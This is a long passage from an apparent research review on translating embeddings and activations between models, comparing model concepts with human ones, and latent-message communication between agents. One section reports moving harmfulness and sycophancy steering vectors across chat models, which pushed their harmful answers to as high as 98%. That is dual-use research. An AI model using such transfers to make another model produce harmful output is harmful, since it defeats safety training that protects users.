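A translation between two models' representations is a function that predicts one model's vector for an item from the other model's vector for it. It is stronger evidence of a match than a similarity score because we can check which items are translated incorrectly. We fit the function on some items, apply it to new ones, and see whether the translated vector for "apple" is closer to the second model's vector for "apple" than to its vector for any other item. Testing both directions can also reveal cases where translation works one way but not the other, which similarity scores don't detect.

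### Learning from pairs

The simplest method is to run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map W that makes

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' vectors for text i. Between two models with 4,096 dimensions, W has nearly 17 million weights. With fewer than 4,096 texts, it can usually fit every pair exactly, even if someone has shuffled one model's texts. Success on those texts therefore proves nothing, and only new items count.

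A Procrustes rotation is more restricted. It can turn or reflect the whole space but can't stretch it, so the distances between the first model's vectors stay the same. We compute it in three steps:

1. Add up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ over all texts to get one matrix.
2. Factor that matrix into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition.
3. Take Q = UVᵀ, the rotation or reflection with the smallest squared error.

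A rotation can fit the pairs exactly only if the two models' dot products already agree. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, prove a version of this for approximate agreement. If the average squared difference between corresponding dot products is at most δ², then

average ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖² ≤ δ√(2D)

where D is the number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, δ = 0.01 guarantees an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80. At δ = 0.05 the guarantee is almost worthless, since it allows the vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Real models did much better than this worst case.

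The researchers tested rotations on document search with seven text embedding models, which give each passage a single vector and are meant to place passages with similar meanings close together. One model processed the queries and another the documents. Without alignment, search failed almost completely. A rotation fitted on 10,000 documents made it work, and more documents added little. In two of the three tasks, replacing a weak query model with a stronger one could greatly improve the results, even though the document vectors still came from the weak model.

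An unconstrained linear map always fits its training pairs at least as well as a rotation does. But it usually gave worse search results than the rotation when the query model was the stronger of the two. Maystre and colleagues suggest that the rotation preserves useful geometry from the stronger model that the unconstrained map distorts.

### vec2vec: learning without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated between embedding models without any paired texts. Their method, vec2vec, needs only a collection of vectors from each model, and the two collections can come from different passages. It has three kinds of component, all small neural networks:

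- Input adapters A₁ and A₂ convert each model's vectors into a common format.
- A network T, which both models share, turns the result into a vector in a shared latent space.
- Output adapters B₁ and B₂ convert shared vectors back into each model's own format.

To translate a vector x from the first model to the second, we compute F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))). Using B₁ in place of B₂ gives R₁(x), which should simply return x. F₂ and R₂ do the same for the second model. Training combines four losses:

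1. The adversarial loss uses discriminators, networks that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same job in the shared latent space.
2. The reconstruction loss, ‖R₁(x) − x‖², penalises changes to a vector that returns to its own model.
3. The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², penalises changes after a trip to the other model and back.
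4. The vector space preservation loss penalises translations that disturb the dot products between passages.

With only the first three losses, a translator could turn every vector about cooking into a realistic one about football, as long as the reverse translator undid the swap. The fourth loss makes this harder because cooking and football are related to other subjects in different ways. In one test, the method matched 91% of passages correctly, but removing the fourth loss, the cycle loss or the latent discriminators reduced this to about zero.

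Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages, then tested it on new ones. They ranked 8,192 candidate vectors from the second model by their similarity to each translated vector. Top-1 is the share of passages for which the correct candidate came first. Random guessing would give a mean rank of about 4,096.

One baseline left the vectors untranslated. The other used optimal transport on an easier problem, because both sets of vectors came from the same texts and only needed to be paired.

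| Direction | vec2vec, top-1 | vec2vec, mean rank | Untranslated, mean rank | Optimal transport, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 1.19 | 4,169 | 2,774 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.82 | 2.56 | 4,081 | 3,877 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row isn't evidence for the method, because GTE and E5 both started from BERT, an older language model, and their vectors were compatible without translation. The same was true of six of the 20 directions tested. In the other 14, top-1 ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, and both baselines did little or no better than guessing.

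However, training was unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only three of 15 runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy in the time allowed. The main results come from the best of several runs, which would be hard to identify without paired texts. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) therefore averaged over runs in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*. On the same collection of texts, vec2vec ranked an average of 41% of candidates above the correct one, compared with 50% for guessing.

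### A rotation is nearly enough

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the neural networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation:

1. Centre each model's vectors and scale them to length 1.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters, and match the clusters whose similarities to one another form the same pattern. Repeat this 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matches.
3. Describe every passage by its similarity to the matched cluster centres. Pair each passage from the first model with the average of the 50 passages from the second that have the most similar descriptions.
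4. Fit a Procrustes rotation to these approximate pairs.
5. Translate the vectors, pair them with their new nearest neighbours, and refit. Repeat many times, blending each new rotation with the last.

Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions, and the mean rank never exceeded 1.10. Dar used 60,000 passages, including the test passages. Each run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while a vec2vec model took one to seven days on a graphics processor. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20. The occasional bad runs still matched about 90% of passages.

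If a near-rotation is enough to translate between these models, they must largely agree on the distances between passages. Language and vision models agree on neighbours but much less on exact distances, so the kind of model matters. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and type of data. Embedding models are trained to place similar texts together, but the activations inside a chat model are not, so the success of vec2vec doesn't show that those activations would translate as easily.

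### Other subjects and kinds of data

The vec2vec translators, trained on Wikipedia passages and search queries, also worked well on tweets but much less well on medical records. When the two models were not both based on BERT, top-1 accuracy on the records ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. For translations from GTR to E5, the correct record ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, so the translations preserved only rough information about a record's subject.

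Translation was also weaker with CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. Top-1 accuracy for text was 0.35 from Granite to CLIP and 0.72 from CLIP to Granite.

Schnaus and colleagues tried the harder task of matching vision models with language models without paired examples. Their method, GeoWarP, resembles Dar's but solves the cluster matching more thoroughly. On average, 15.4% of candidates were closer than the correct one. Among 5,000 captions, that would place about 770 wrong captions ahead of the right one, compared with three for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. vec2vec generally performed close to chance on this task.

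The rough match still carried some meaning. When the researchers mapped pictures into a language model's space and chose the nearest class name, they averaged 47.4% accuracy with ten classes. The match also mostly held when the pictures and captions came from different collections, so it didn't depend on hidden picture-caption pairs.

Centred kernel alignment predicted well where the method would work, explaining 69% of the variation in success across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. But computing it requires paired items, so someone with no pairs can't use it to decide whether to trust a translation. A few pairs help a great deal. With up to 20, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method.

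### Finding the text and conveying the concept

A top-1 score of 0.99 means that a translated vector almost always identifies the original text among thousands of others. A receiver could identify the text this way without being able to apply any of its concepts to a new case. Jha and colleagues also tried to reconstruct texts from translated vectors. For some pairs of models, an AI judge found that up to 80% of the reconstructed emails revealed something about the original, but the judge only had to decide whether a reconstruction leaked any information. One email about trades, addressed to John, was reconstructed as "future transactions may await John G".

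Their test with labels is closer to communicating a concept. They translated the vector for a medical record, compared it with the second model's vectors for 2,673 disease descriptions, and checked whether any of the ten nearest was correct. Without translation, the models succeeded on 76 to 100% of records. With translation, the figure was 9 to 36% when at least one of the models wasn't based on BERT. The gap shows that most of what the receiver needed to identify the disease was lost, though the researchers stress that the method worked for some diseases that never appeared in its training data. On tweets, which were labeled with 19 broad topics, translated vectors did about as well as untranslated ones.

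Another test is to give the translated vectors to a classifier already trained to recognize a concept. Maystre and colleagues trained classifiers for 19 film genres on one version of a recommendation model, then gave them rotated vectors from later versions. The classifiers performed better on rotated vectors than on vectors transformed by an unconstrained linear map. The test films were not in the classifiers' training data, so the classifiers were applying a concept of genre rather than recalling individual titles.

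### Moving concept vectors between language models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a steering vector for a concept from one chat model, passed it through a linear map, and added it to another model's activations. The models were Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The eleven concepts included harmfulness, happiness, fear, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

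To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 50 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. The last two columns below differ only in which texts they used to fit the map and how strongly they applied the vector.

| Source and receiver | No vector | Receiver's own vector | Map from texts about harm | Map from texts about another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
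| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36% |
| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 4% | 100% | 98% | 64% |

The map itself may account for most of the apparently near-perfect communication in the fourth column. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is the average difference between activations on texts with and without the concept. Huang and colleagues fitted the map on those same texts, using at most 2,000 per concept for activations with at least 3,584 dimensions. With fewer texts than dimensions, a linear map can usually reproduce the receiver's activations on every text, so it also turns the source's average difference into the receiver's own. This would happen even if the two models had no concept in common. Consistent with this explanation, Llama 2's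 probability of choosing the matching answer on one of the seven concepts was 60.00% with its own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% with the two transferred ones. The harmfulness vector is a different combination of such differences, so the map could carry it over in much the same way.

The last column is therefore the fairer test, and it still shows a substantial effect. A map fitted without any texts about harm raised the share of harmful answers from almost none to between 32 and 94%. This is good evidence that the models share some structure beyond the fitted texts. The effect varied by concept, though. Neither transferred fear vector made Llama 2's answers more fearful. In the full table of results for maps fitted without texts about the concept being tested, 22 of 108 comparisons were worse than with no vector. The researchers also adjusted the vector's strength by hand for four of the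 concepts, including harmfulness, and this adjustment makes success more likely.

They also moved the harmfulness vector from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion. The small model gave harmful answers at most 54% of the time with its own vector, while the large one did so at least 86% of the time with the transferred vector. The large model may be better at acting on the concept. But this map was also learned from texts about harm, so the small model may have contributed little.

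### Matching concepts by their relations alone

Unpaired translation bears on an older question in philosophy and psychology about whether two people's concepts can be matched using only the relations among concepts within each mind. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, argue that they can. In their example, Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks they grow from seeds. The two mushroom concepts can still correspond if they have similar relations to each person's other concepts.

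Their algorithm gives every possible match between a concept q of Joan's and a concept x of John's a strength C(q, x) between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. With n concepts on each side, the support for a match is

R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) C(r, y) / (n − 1)

summed over Joan's other concepts r and John's other concepts y. D is the distance between two concepts within one person's system. A match gains strength if q and x are at similar distances from concepts that already seem to match, and loses strength if either has a strong rival match.

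Goldstone and Rogosky tested this on random points, shifting each point slightly to make the second system. When the typical shift was 0.3%, the algorithm matched every concept correctly in fewer than half of trials with three concepts, 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. Larger systems were easier because each concept had a more distinctive set of relations. But when the shift was 0.6%, the algorithm matched all fifteen concepts in only 17% of trials, so it needs the two systems to agree very closely.

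If a system of concepts is symmetric, the relations between its concepts aren't enough to determine which concept matches which in another system. Suppose a sender has four concepts, where two that differ only in colour are 1 apart, two that differ only in shape are 2 apart, and two that differ in both are 3 apart.

| | Red triangle | Green triangle | Red square | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
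| Red triangle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Green triangle | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Red square | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Green square | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a receiver represents the same four concepts with the same distances between them, but we don't know which representation corresponds to which concept. Of the 24 ways to match them, four preserve every distance: the correct one, one that swaps red with green, one that swaps triangles with squares, and one that does both. The three incorrect matchings get every concept wrong, so choosing at random among the four gets one concept in four right on average, which is no better than choosing at random among all 24.

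A single known match, such as the one for the red triangle, would settle the other three. Adding a fifth concept at a different distance from each of the four would also settle the matches. In Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, one known match likewise improved many others. Large collections of text probably have few exact symmetries, which may be why unpaired translation works so well on them. Near-symmetries are more worrying, because a translator might swap left and right throughout and still have an excellent average score.

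Another objection concerns what similarity means. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content is its position in a space of possible brain states, so two people's concepts are similar if their positions are similar. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that we can't compare positions in two spaces unless we already know that the axes stand for the same things. Fodor later made a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose two people have similar concepts of George Washington because they share many beliefs about him. If those beliefs are identical, similarity depends on identical content after all. If they are only similar, the explanation is circular.

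Goldstone and Rogosky reply that their algorithm compares distances within one system with distances within another, and never compares contents or axes. The correspondence it finds doesn't require the concepts to be identical. This answers the objection about axes, and mini-vec2vec supports the reply because it finds the rotation between two sets of axes without information about what any axis stands for. But Goldstone and Rogosky still assume that "distance" means the same kind of thing in both systems. If Joan judged similarity by appearance and John by use, the algorithm could match concepts that have little to do with each other. Unpaired translation avoids much of this problem because the models have similar training and process similar texts, so they share more than their geometry.

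Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that a correct match also doesn't show what the matched concepts refer to. *Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) therefore presents a model that combines relations between concepts with their connections to the outside world. A receiver that can already apply its own concept of a mushroom needs only the match, but an observer who understands neither system would also need to see at least some of the concepts applied to real things.

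## Comparing a model's concepts with people's

Researchers use judgements and brain activity to infer how people arrange concepts, because they can't record a person's concepts as a list of numbers. They then check whether a model's activations arrange the same concepts in a similar way.

### Measuring human concepts

Four kinds of human data are common.

| Data | What people do | What researchers compute from the activations |
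|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | Rate how alike two things are | The similarity of the two activations |
| Odd-one-out choices | Pick the item that belongs least among three | The item that remains after pairing the two most similar |
| Feature norms | Say which properties a thing has, or rate it on a scale such as size | A reading of the same property |
| Brain recordings | Look at pictures or listen to stories | A prediction of the brain activity, often from a linear map |

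For example, given "apple", "pear" and "hammer", if the activations for "apple" and "pear" are the most similar pair, the prediction is that people will pick "hammer" as the odd one out. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Much recent work uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12,340 people made 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about pictures from THINGS. An algorithm then used the choices to give each object a vector, placing objects that people judged similar close together.

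Some studies collect ratings from a model, as they would from a person, without examining its activations. This works with models whose activations are not public, and it gives people and models much the same test. But it measures the model's answers, which can leave out information that its activations contain, as the probes for harmful behaviour showed. Studies of activations are more relevant to communication through activations.

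### How well people agree with one another

We can't expect a model to match people better than they match one another. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked half of 1,799 people about animals and the other half about US politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Every question came up twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

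A statistical model then sorted people into groups whose members answered alike. It used few groups unless people's answers differed too much for inconsistency to explain. With up to 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The researchers also estimated how many versions they had missed, using a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that at least 10 to 30 versions exist even for common nouns. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14 to 70% for animals and from 13 to 33% for politicians.

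In a second experiment, 1,000 other people said whether the animals or politicians had various properties, and their answers gave similar numbers of versions. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

The exact numbers are uncertain. People may have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more consistent and make ordinary noise look like a difference in concepts. The paper also reports that two people gave the same answer only 50% of the time on average, and 33% for one concept. The 33% is too low to be average simple agreement on questions with two options, because two random people agree about half the time even when opinion is evenly split. The count of versions doesn't depend on these figures, though, and two quite different tasks gave similar counts.

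People were mostly unaware of the differences. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. A person exchanging concepts with a model could easily make the same mistake.

People can communicate without having identical concepts because a conversation usually depends on only a few distinctions, which they share. *Avoiding Conflict*, whose subtitle states that coordination between speakers does not require conceptual agreement, notes that expertise is one source of variation in what people know about a word. An ornithologist knows more about finches than a child does, but both can point out the finch at a bird feeder. A sensible standard for a model is therefore that its concepts differ from people's no more than people's differ from one another, and that it agrees with the receiver on the distinctions the task needs.

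Brain recordings show that people also have much in common, even for abstract concepts. In *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, researchers trained a classifier on brain activity from all but one of a group of English speakers, then tested it on the remaining person. The classifier ranked 28 concepts by how well each fitted the recording. A score of 1 would mean the right concept always came first, and guessing would give 0.5. Scores averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.58 for "equality" to 0.94 for "subtraction". Between English and Mandarin speakers, "forgiveness" scored 0.80, but "probability" scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

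### The noise ceiling

Human ratings contain random error, which lowers their correlation with any model. Suppose each average rating is a true value plus an error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from the true values. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the participants into two halves, correlating the halves' average ratings, and adjusting for the smaller groups. Then

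observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

so dividing the observed correlation by √reliability corrects for the error. If a model correlates with people at 0.60 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.80, the corrected value is 0.60/√0.80, or about 0.67. Even a perfect model would be expected to reach only √0.80, or about 0.89, on these data. This limit is the noise ceiling. If the model's own ratings vary from run to run, they need the same correction.

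The correction treats every disagreement between people as error, but Marti and colleagues found that some disagreements reflect different concepts. Suppose half the participants group penguins with chickens because both are birds, and the other half group them with seals because both swim in cold seas. The average rating would put penguins somewhere in between, so a model could match the average perfectly without matching any participant's ratings.

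*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this problem in a study that used only ratings. Eight people had rated every pair among 67 nouns, and the researchers gave GPT-4o the same task 24 times, each time under a different assumed name. The model's average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.740, but its runs agreed with one another far more than the people did, and the runs matched any one person only moderately.

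In the same study, people's ratings of the words for 55 of the objects correlated at 0.729 with vectors based on other people's choices about pictures. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those vectors at 0.686. On average, the model's ratings predicted the choices about pictures almost as well as people's ratings did.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested activations directly in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave a model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the representation it formed before producing the word "moon". A description avoids the ambiguity of a word such as "bat". Each prompt began with a few other descriptions and their correct words, to show the model the task.

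The main model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained only to predict text. It produced exactly the right word for about 80% of descriptions when the prompt contained one example, and for 89% when it contained 24.

The researchers also checked whether the model was just copying labels from the prompt. They put the test description in the prompt with a false label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, so it must have used the description and its relation to the other examples, not only the label it had just seen.

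They then used the activations to predict human judgements and compared the results with those from word vectors and from sense vectors, which give each meaning of a word its own vector.

| Test | Llama's activations | Word vectors | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Odd-one-out choices predicted | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

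Guessing would score 33.3% on the odd-one-out choices, and the noise ceiling was 67.7%. Llama's activations got 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling and the sense vectors got 48%, so the language model's advantage on this test was modest. The people had also seen pictures, while the model had only descriptions.

Xu and colleagues also predicted ratings on 52 scales, such as how fast various animals are. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.817, or 0.871 after correction for reliability. Applying the formula above to the median correlation and the median reliability, 0.954, gives only 0.84. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the median of 52 separately corrected correlations can differ from this value.

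The activations also predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, including areas that respond to particular categories such as faces or places. In the areas responsible for the earliest stages of vision, vectors based on human similarity judgements captured information that the activations lacked.

This is good evidence that the activations contain concepts arranged somewhat like people's, but weaker evidence that the model uses them. Xu and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

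### What makes a model's answers more human-like

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 models whose weights are public. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They turned each model's answers into vectors and fitted these to the human vectors by rotating and rescaling them. They then calculated how much of the variance in the human vectors the fitted vectors explained.

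Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit after the researchers allowed for the models' other characteristics. Wider layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted a better fit. Models with more parameters tended to fit better, with a correlation of 0.45, but the number of parameters was not a significant predictor once the analysis included the other factors.

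The researchers conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. But their method can't rule out a simpler explanation, that tuned models are better at answering the questions. A model without instruction tuning might represent lions and banjos much as people do and still answer a multiple-choice question badly. Xu and colleagues used only models without instruction tuning, and the activations of their main model still fitted human judgements well.

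Two comparisons also suggest that the test only weakly distinguishes good models. Static word vectors fitted the human data notably well, though they come from a much smaller system than any of the language models. GPT-5.4 fitted the data less well than some models that score much lower on reasoning tests. Because the 128 objects are varied, much of the structure in the data probably comes from broad categories such as animals and furniture, which even simple word vectors capture.

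### Senses, emotions and social meaning

Models trained on text match people less well on concepts that depend on the senses. Xu and colleagues found that their model's predictions were worst when people had chosen the odd one out by colour or texture. When they used the activations to predict the human vectors, the gaps were again largest for colour, followed by texture and shape. They compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colour mainly by inference and differ from sighted people in what they know about it. Text may therefore be a poor source of sensory knowledge.

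Training on pictures hasn't clearly solved the problem. In the study of 77 models, those trained on images as well as text matched people no better on average than text-only models, and slightly worse after allowing for other factors. There were few such models, so this result is tentative. Ogg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's similarity ratings for pictures correlated at 0.606 with the vectors from human choices. The correlation rose to 0.653 when the model first described each picture and then compared the descriptions.

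*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) reports larger differences between models and people outside the senses. The researchers recorded brain activity from one Mandarin speaker telling eight stories and from 22 people listening to the recording. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten scales, including perception, movement, space, animacy, emotion and social content. The study therefore compares the models' ratings rather than their activations.

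Hong and colleagues used the ratings to estimate which part of the speaker's brain activity related to each scale, then used that part to predict the listeners' activity. Overall, the models' ratings worked about as well as people's ratings, even for GPT-3.5, whose ratings were the least like people's. Overall prediction of brain activity is therefore a poor test of whether a model shares human concepts.

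The differences appeared in the separate scales and were largest for animacy, emotion and social content. Larger models came closer to people on most scales, though not on emotion or causality. The ranking by size is only approximate, since OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its models. Perception and movement didn't show the largest differences, which suggests that a lack of sensory experience isn't the main cause. Hong and colleagues suggest that emotional and social experience also shapes human concepts in ways that text only partly captures.

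The similarity between the speaker's and listeners' brain activity also predicted how well individual listeners understood the stories, explaining 34 to 38% of the variation in their scores. This is evidence that shared meaning matters for communication between people. However, the result comes from 21 listeners, after the researchers excluded one, and most did very well on the comprehension test. The analysis also used 1,000 measurements to predict those 21 scores, so a larger study could give a very different figure.

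### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, such as those people learn with little teaching, form convex regions in the space where the mind arranges things. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so if two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) notes that Gärdenfors drew on evidence about how people divide up colours and how easily they learn convex regions.

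Convexity would make concepts easier to learn because a learner who has seen two examples of a concept can infer that everything between them belongs to it too. It would also make concepts easier to share. If each concept has a typical example and every new case belongs to the concept whose typical example is nearest, the resulting regions are always convex. A sender could then communicate a set of concepts by giving the typical example of each, if the receiver measures distance in the same way.

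The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so a combined concept like "red and triangular" has the same advantages as "red". "Red or blue" isn't convex, because the line between red and blue passes through purple.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in neural networks in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they:

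1. took pairs of inputs that the model assigned to the same class, such as two pictures of cats;
2. found ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations at a given layer;
3. passed each point through the rest of the network and counted how many it still classified as cats.

To measure graph convexity, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The score was the share of intermediate activations on the path that belonged to the same class, or 1 if the two members were directly linked.

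The two measures can give the same concept different scores. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in an evenly spaced circle, with each day linked only to the days before and after it. A straight boundary can separate the five weekdays from the weekend, so "weekday" can have a Euclidean score of 1. But the shortest route from Monday to Friday runs through Sunday and Saturday, so that pair has a graph score of 0. The other nine pairs of weekdays score 1, so the average graph score for "weekday" is 0.9.

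Tětková and colleagues found approximate convexity in models of images, sound, human movement, text and medical images. Training a model for a specific task generally made the regions for its classes more convex. After this training, the model tended to be best at recognising the classes whose regions had been more convex beforehand, which supports Gärdenfors's claim about learning. Jensen (2025) reports the same main findings in the Technical University of Denmark's account of the work's publication in *Nature Communications*.

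For models without task-specific training, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the last layer and used its predictions to define the classes. This guarantees perfect Euclidean convexity at that layer, because the regions of a linear classifier are always convex. If "cat" has a higher score than "dog" at both ends of a line, it has a higher score all along the line, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear. Only the earlier layers therefore provide evidence about these models.

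The study also didn't test whether convex concepts are easier to communicate. Two models can both have convex concepts but put the boundaries in different places. In the pepper example, the receiver's single concept for red and orange could be convex, and half the peppers would still go into the wrong crate.

### Whether alignment predicts successful communication

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analysed this question as a game. Alice has seen a new object and Bob hasn't. Alice can only tell Bob which of two familiar objects is closer to the new one, and Bob has to work out where the object belongs among all the familiar ones. Suppose their representations disagree on a random share ε of such comparisons. Each answer then conveys at most

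C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C.

| Comparisons on which they agree | Bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation between agreement and learning, with learning worst at medium agreement. Agreement of 10% is as good as 90% if Bob knows that they usually disagree, because he can then reverse every answer. The formula also assumes that disagreements are random. If Bob has one concept for both red and orange, asking more questions about the difference won't help.

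To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They then measured how well each model learned new categories of pictures from 1 to 80 examples. The models most like people learned best, and the models least like people did better than those in the middle. Alignment with people predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look less like the pictures people had judged.

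The improvement at low alignment may have a different cause from the one in the theory. In the theory, learning is worst at 50% agreement, while the experiments compared the models with the highest and lowest alignment with those nearest the average. Every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well, so the design of a few families could account for some of the pattern. The models also learned from labelled pictures, with no human teacher or student.

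The teaching experiment by Sucholutsky and colleagues provides more direct evidence because its students were people. Some students saw an empty grid of 36 cells and others saw a grid of 49 stick-figure dinosaurs, with one label revealed for each category. Each version had six teachers with 20 students each. The teachers' grids differed in how well they matched the students'.

Students generally did better with better-aligned teachers, so the relation was not U-shaped. When the categories ran in columns, the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the empty grid. With only six teachers in each case, the 0.59 correlation could easily be due to chance. The students couldn't know how the teacher's grid differed from their own, so they couldn't correct for it as Bob does in the theory. This suggests that poor alignment does less harm when the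 receiver knows how the two arrangements differ, or has a translation between them.

An overall alignment score is still a weak guide to who should teach whom. The researchers simulated 1,000 students and up to 30 teachers, and assigned students to teachers in several ways. The table gives the students' average accuracy when students and teachers were generated independently and when they were generated in similar groups.

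| How students got a teacher | Independent | Similar groups |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 33% |
| Teacher with the fewest errors | 39% | 37% |
| Best combination of alignment and errors | 39% | 38% |
| Best possible assignment | 49% | 43% |

Taking alignment into account raised students' average accuracy by at most one percentage point. It helped the top tenth of students more, raising their accuracy from 57% to 61% when the groups were independent. Much larger gains were possible, but error rate and overall alignment together weren't enough to identify the right teachers. A single score can't show whether a particular student will interpret the few examples a teacher chooses in the same way as the teacher.

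In other simulations, teachers chose examples to suit their students' own arrangements. This worked well with one student, but average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew and the students' arrangements became more varied. A message that suits one receiver may therefore be a poor choice for many.

### Beyond everyday objects

Most of these studies used animals, tools and other things people can point to. Studdiford and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words and again found that instruction tuning predicted a better fit. Xu and colleagues extended their description task to abstract words, but there they measured only whether the model could find the right word, not whether it arranged the concepts as people do.

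Studdiford and colleagues found that, even among everyday objects, models matched people better on the more concrete and typical ones and worse on those whose names have several meanings. The match could therefore be worse for concepts such as "equity" or "proof", though data on everyday objects can't show how much worse. Technical concepts are also harder to study because most volunteers in a large online survey don't know them. Only specialists could give useful similarity ratings for types of mathematical proof, for example.

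If people don't yet have a concept, there is no human data on it to compare with the model's. A model could match people on every familiar object and still have a new concept that none of these tests would detect. If a test included cases where the new concept changed the model's judgements, the model would score lower because of the difference that made the concept worth communicating.

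## Sending activations from one model to another

The most direct way to test whether activations can convey a concept is to send them to another model and observe what it does. A latent message consists of activations, or vectors computed from them, that one model passes to another in place of text. When models communicate in text, as Liu describes it, the sender converts its state into tokens and the receiver converts the tokens back into its own vectors, whereas a latent message skips both conversions.

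Text also leaves out the other words the sender was likely to write. If a model writes "red", the reader can't tell whether "orange" was almost as likely, but the hidden state just before that word determines the probabilities of both. However, the receiver hasn't been trained to use another model's hidden states. Interlat solves this by training the receiver, and LatentMAS by using copies of the same model.

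### Interlat: hidden states through a trained adapter

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built Interlat for pairs of agents, which are language models that act in steps. One agent plans, and the other carries out the plan in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A message travels like this:

1. The sender writes a plan. Just before each token, the system records the hidden state at the last layer, so a plan of 400 tokens gives 400 vectors.
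2. An adapter, made of a small attention layer and a projection, rescales and reinterprets the vectors.
3. The system inserts the results into the receiver's input between two markers, where the vectors for the plan's tokens would otherwise go.
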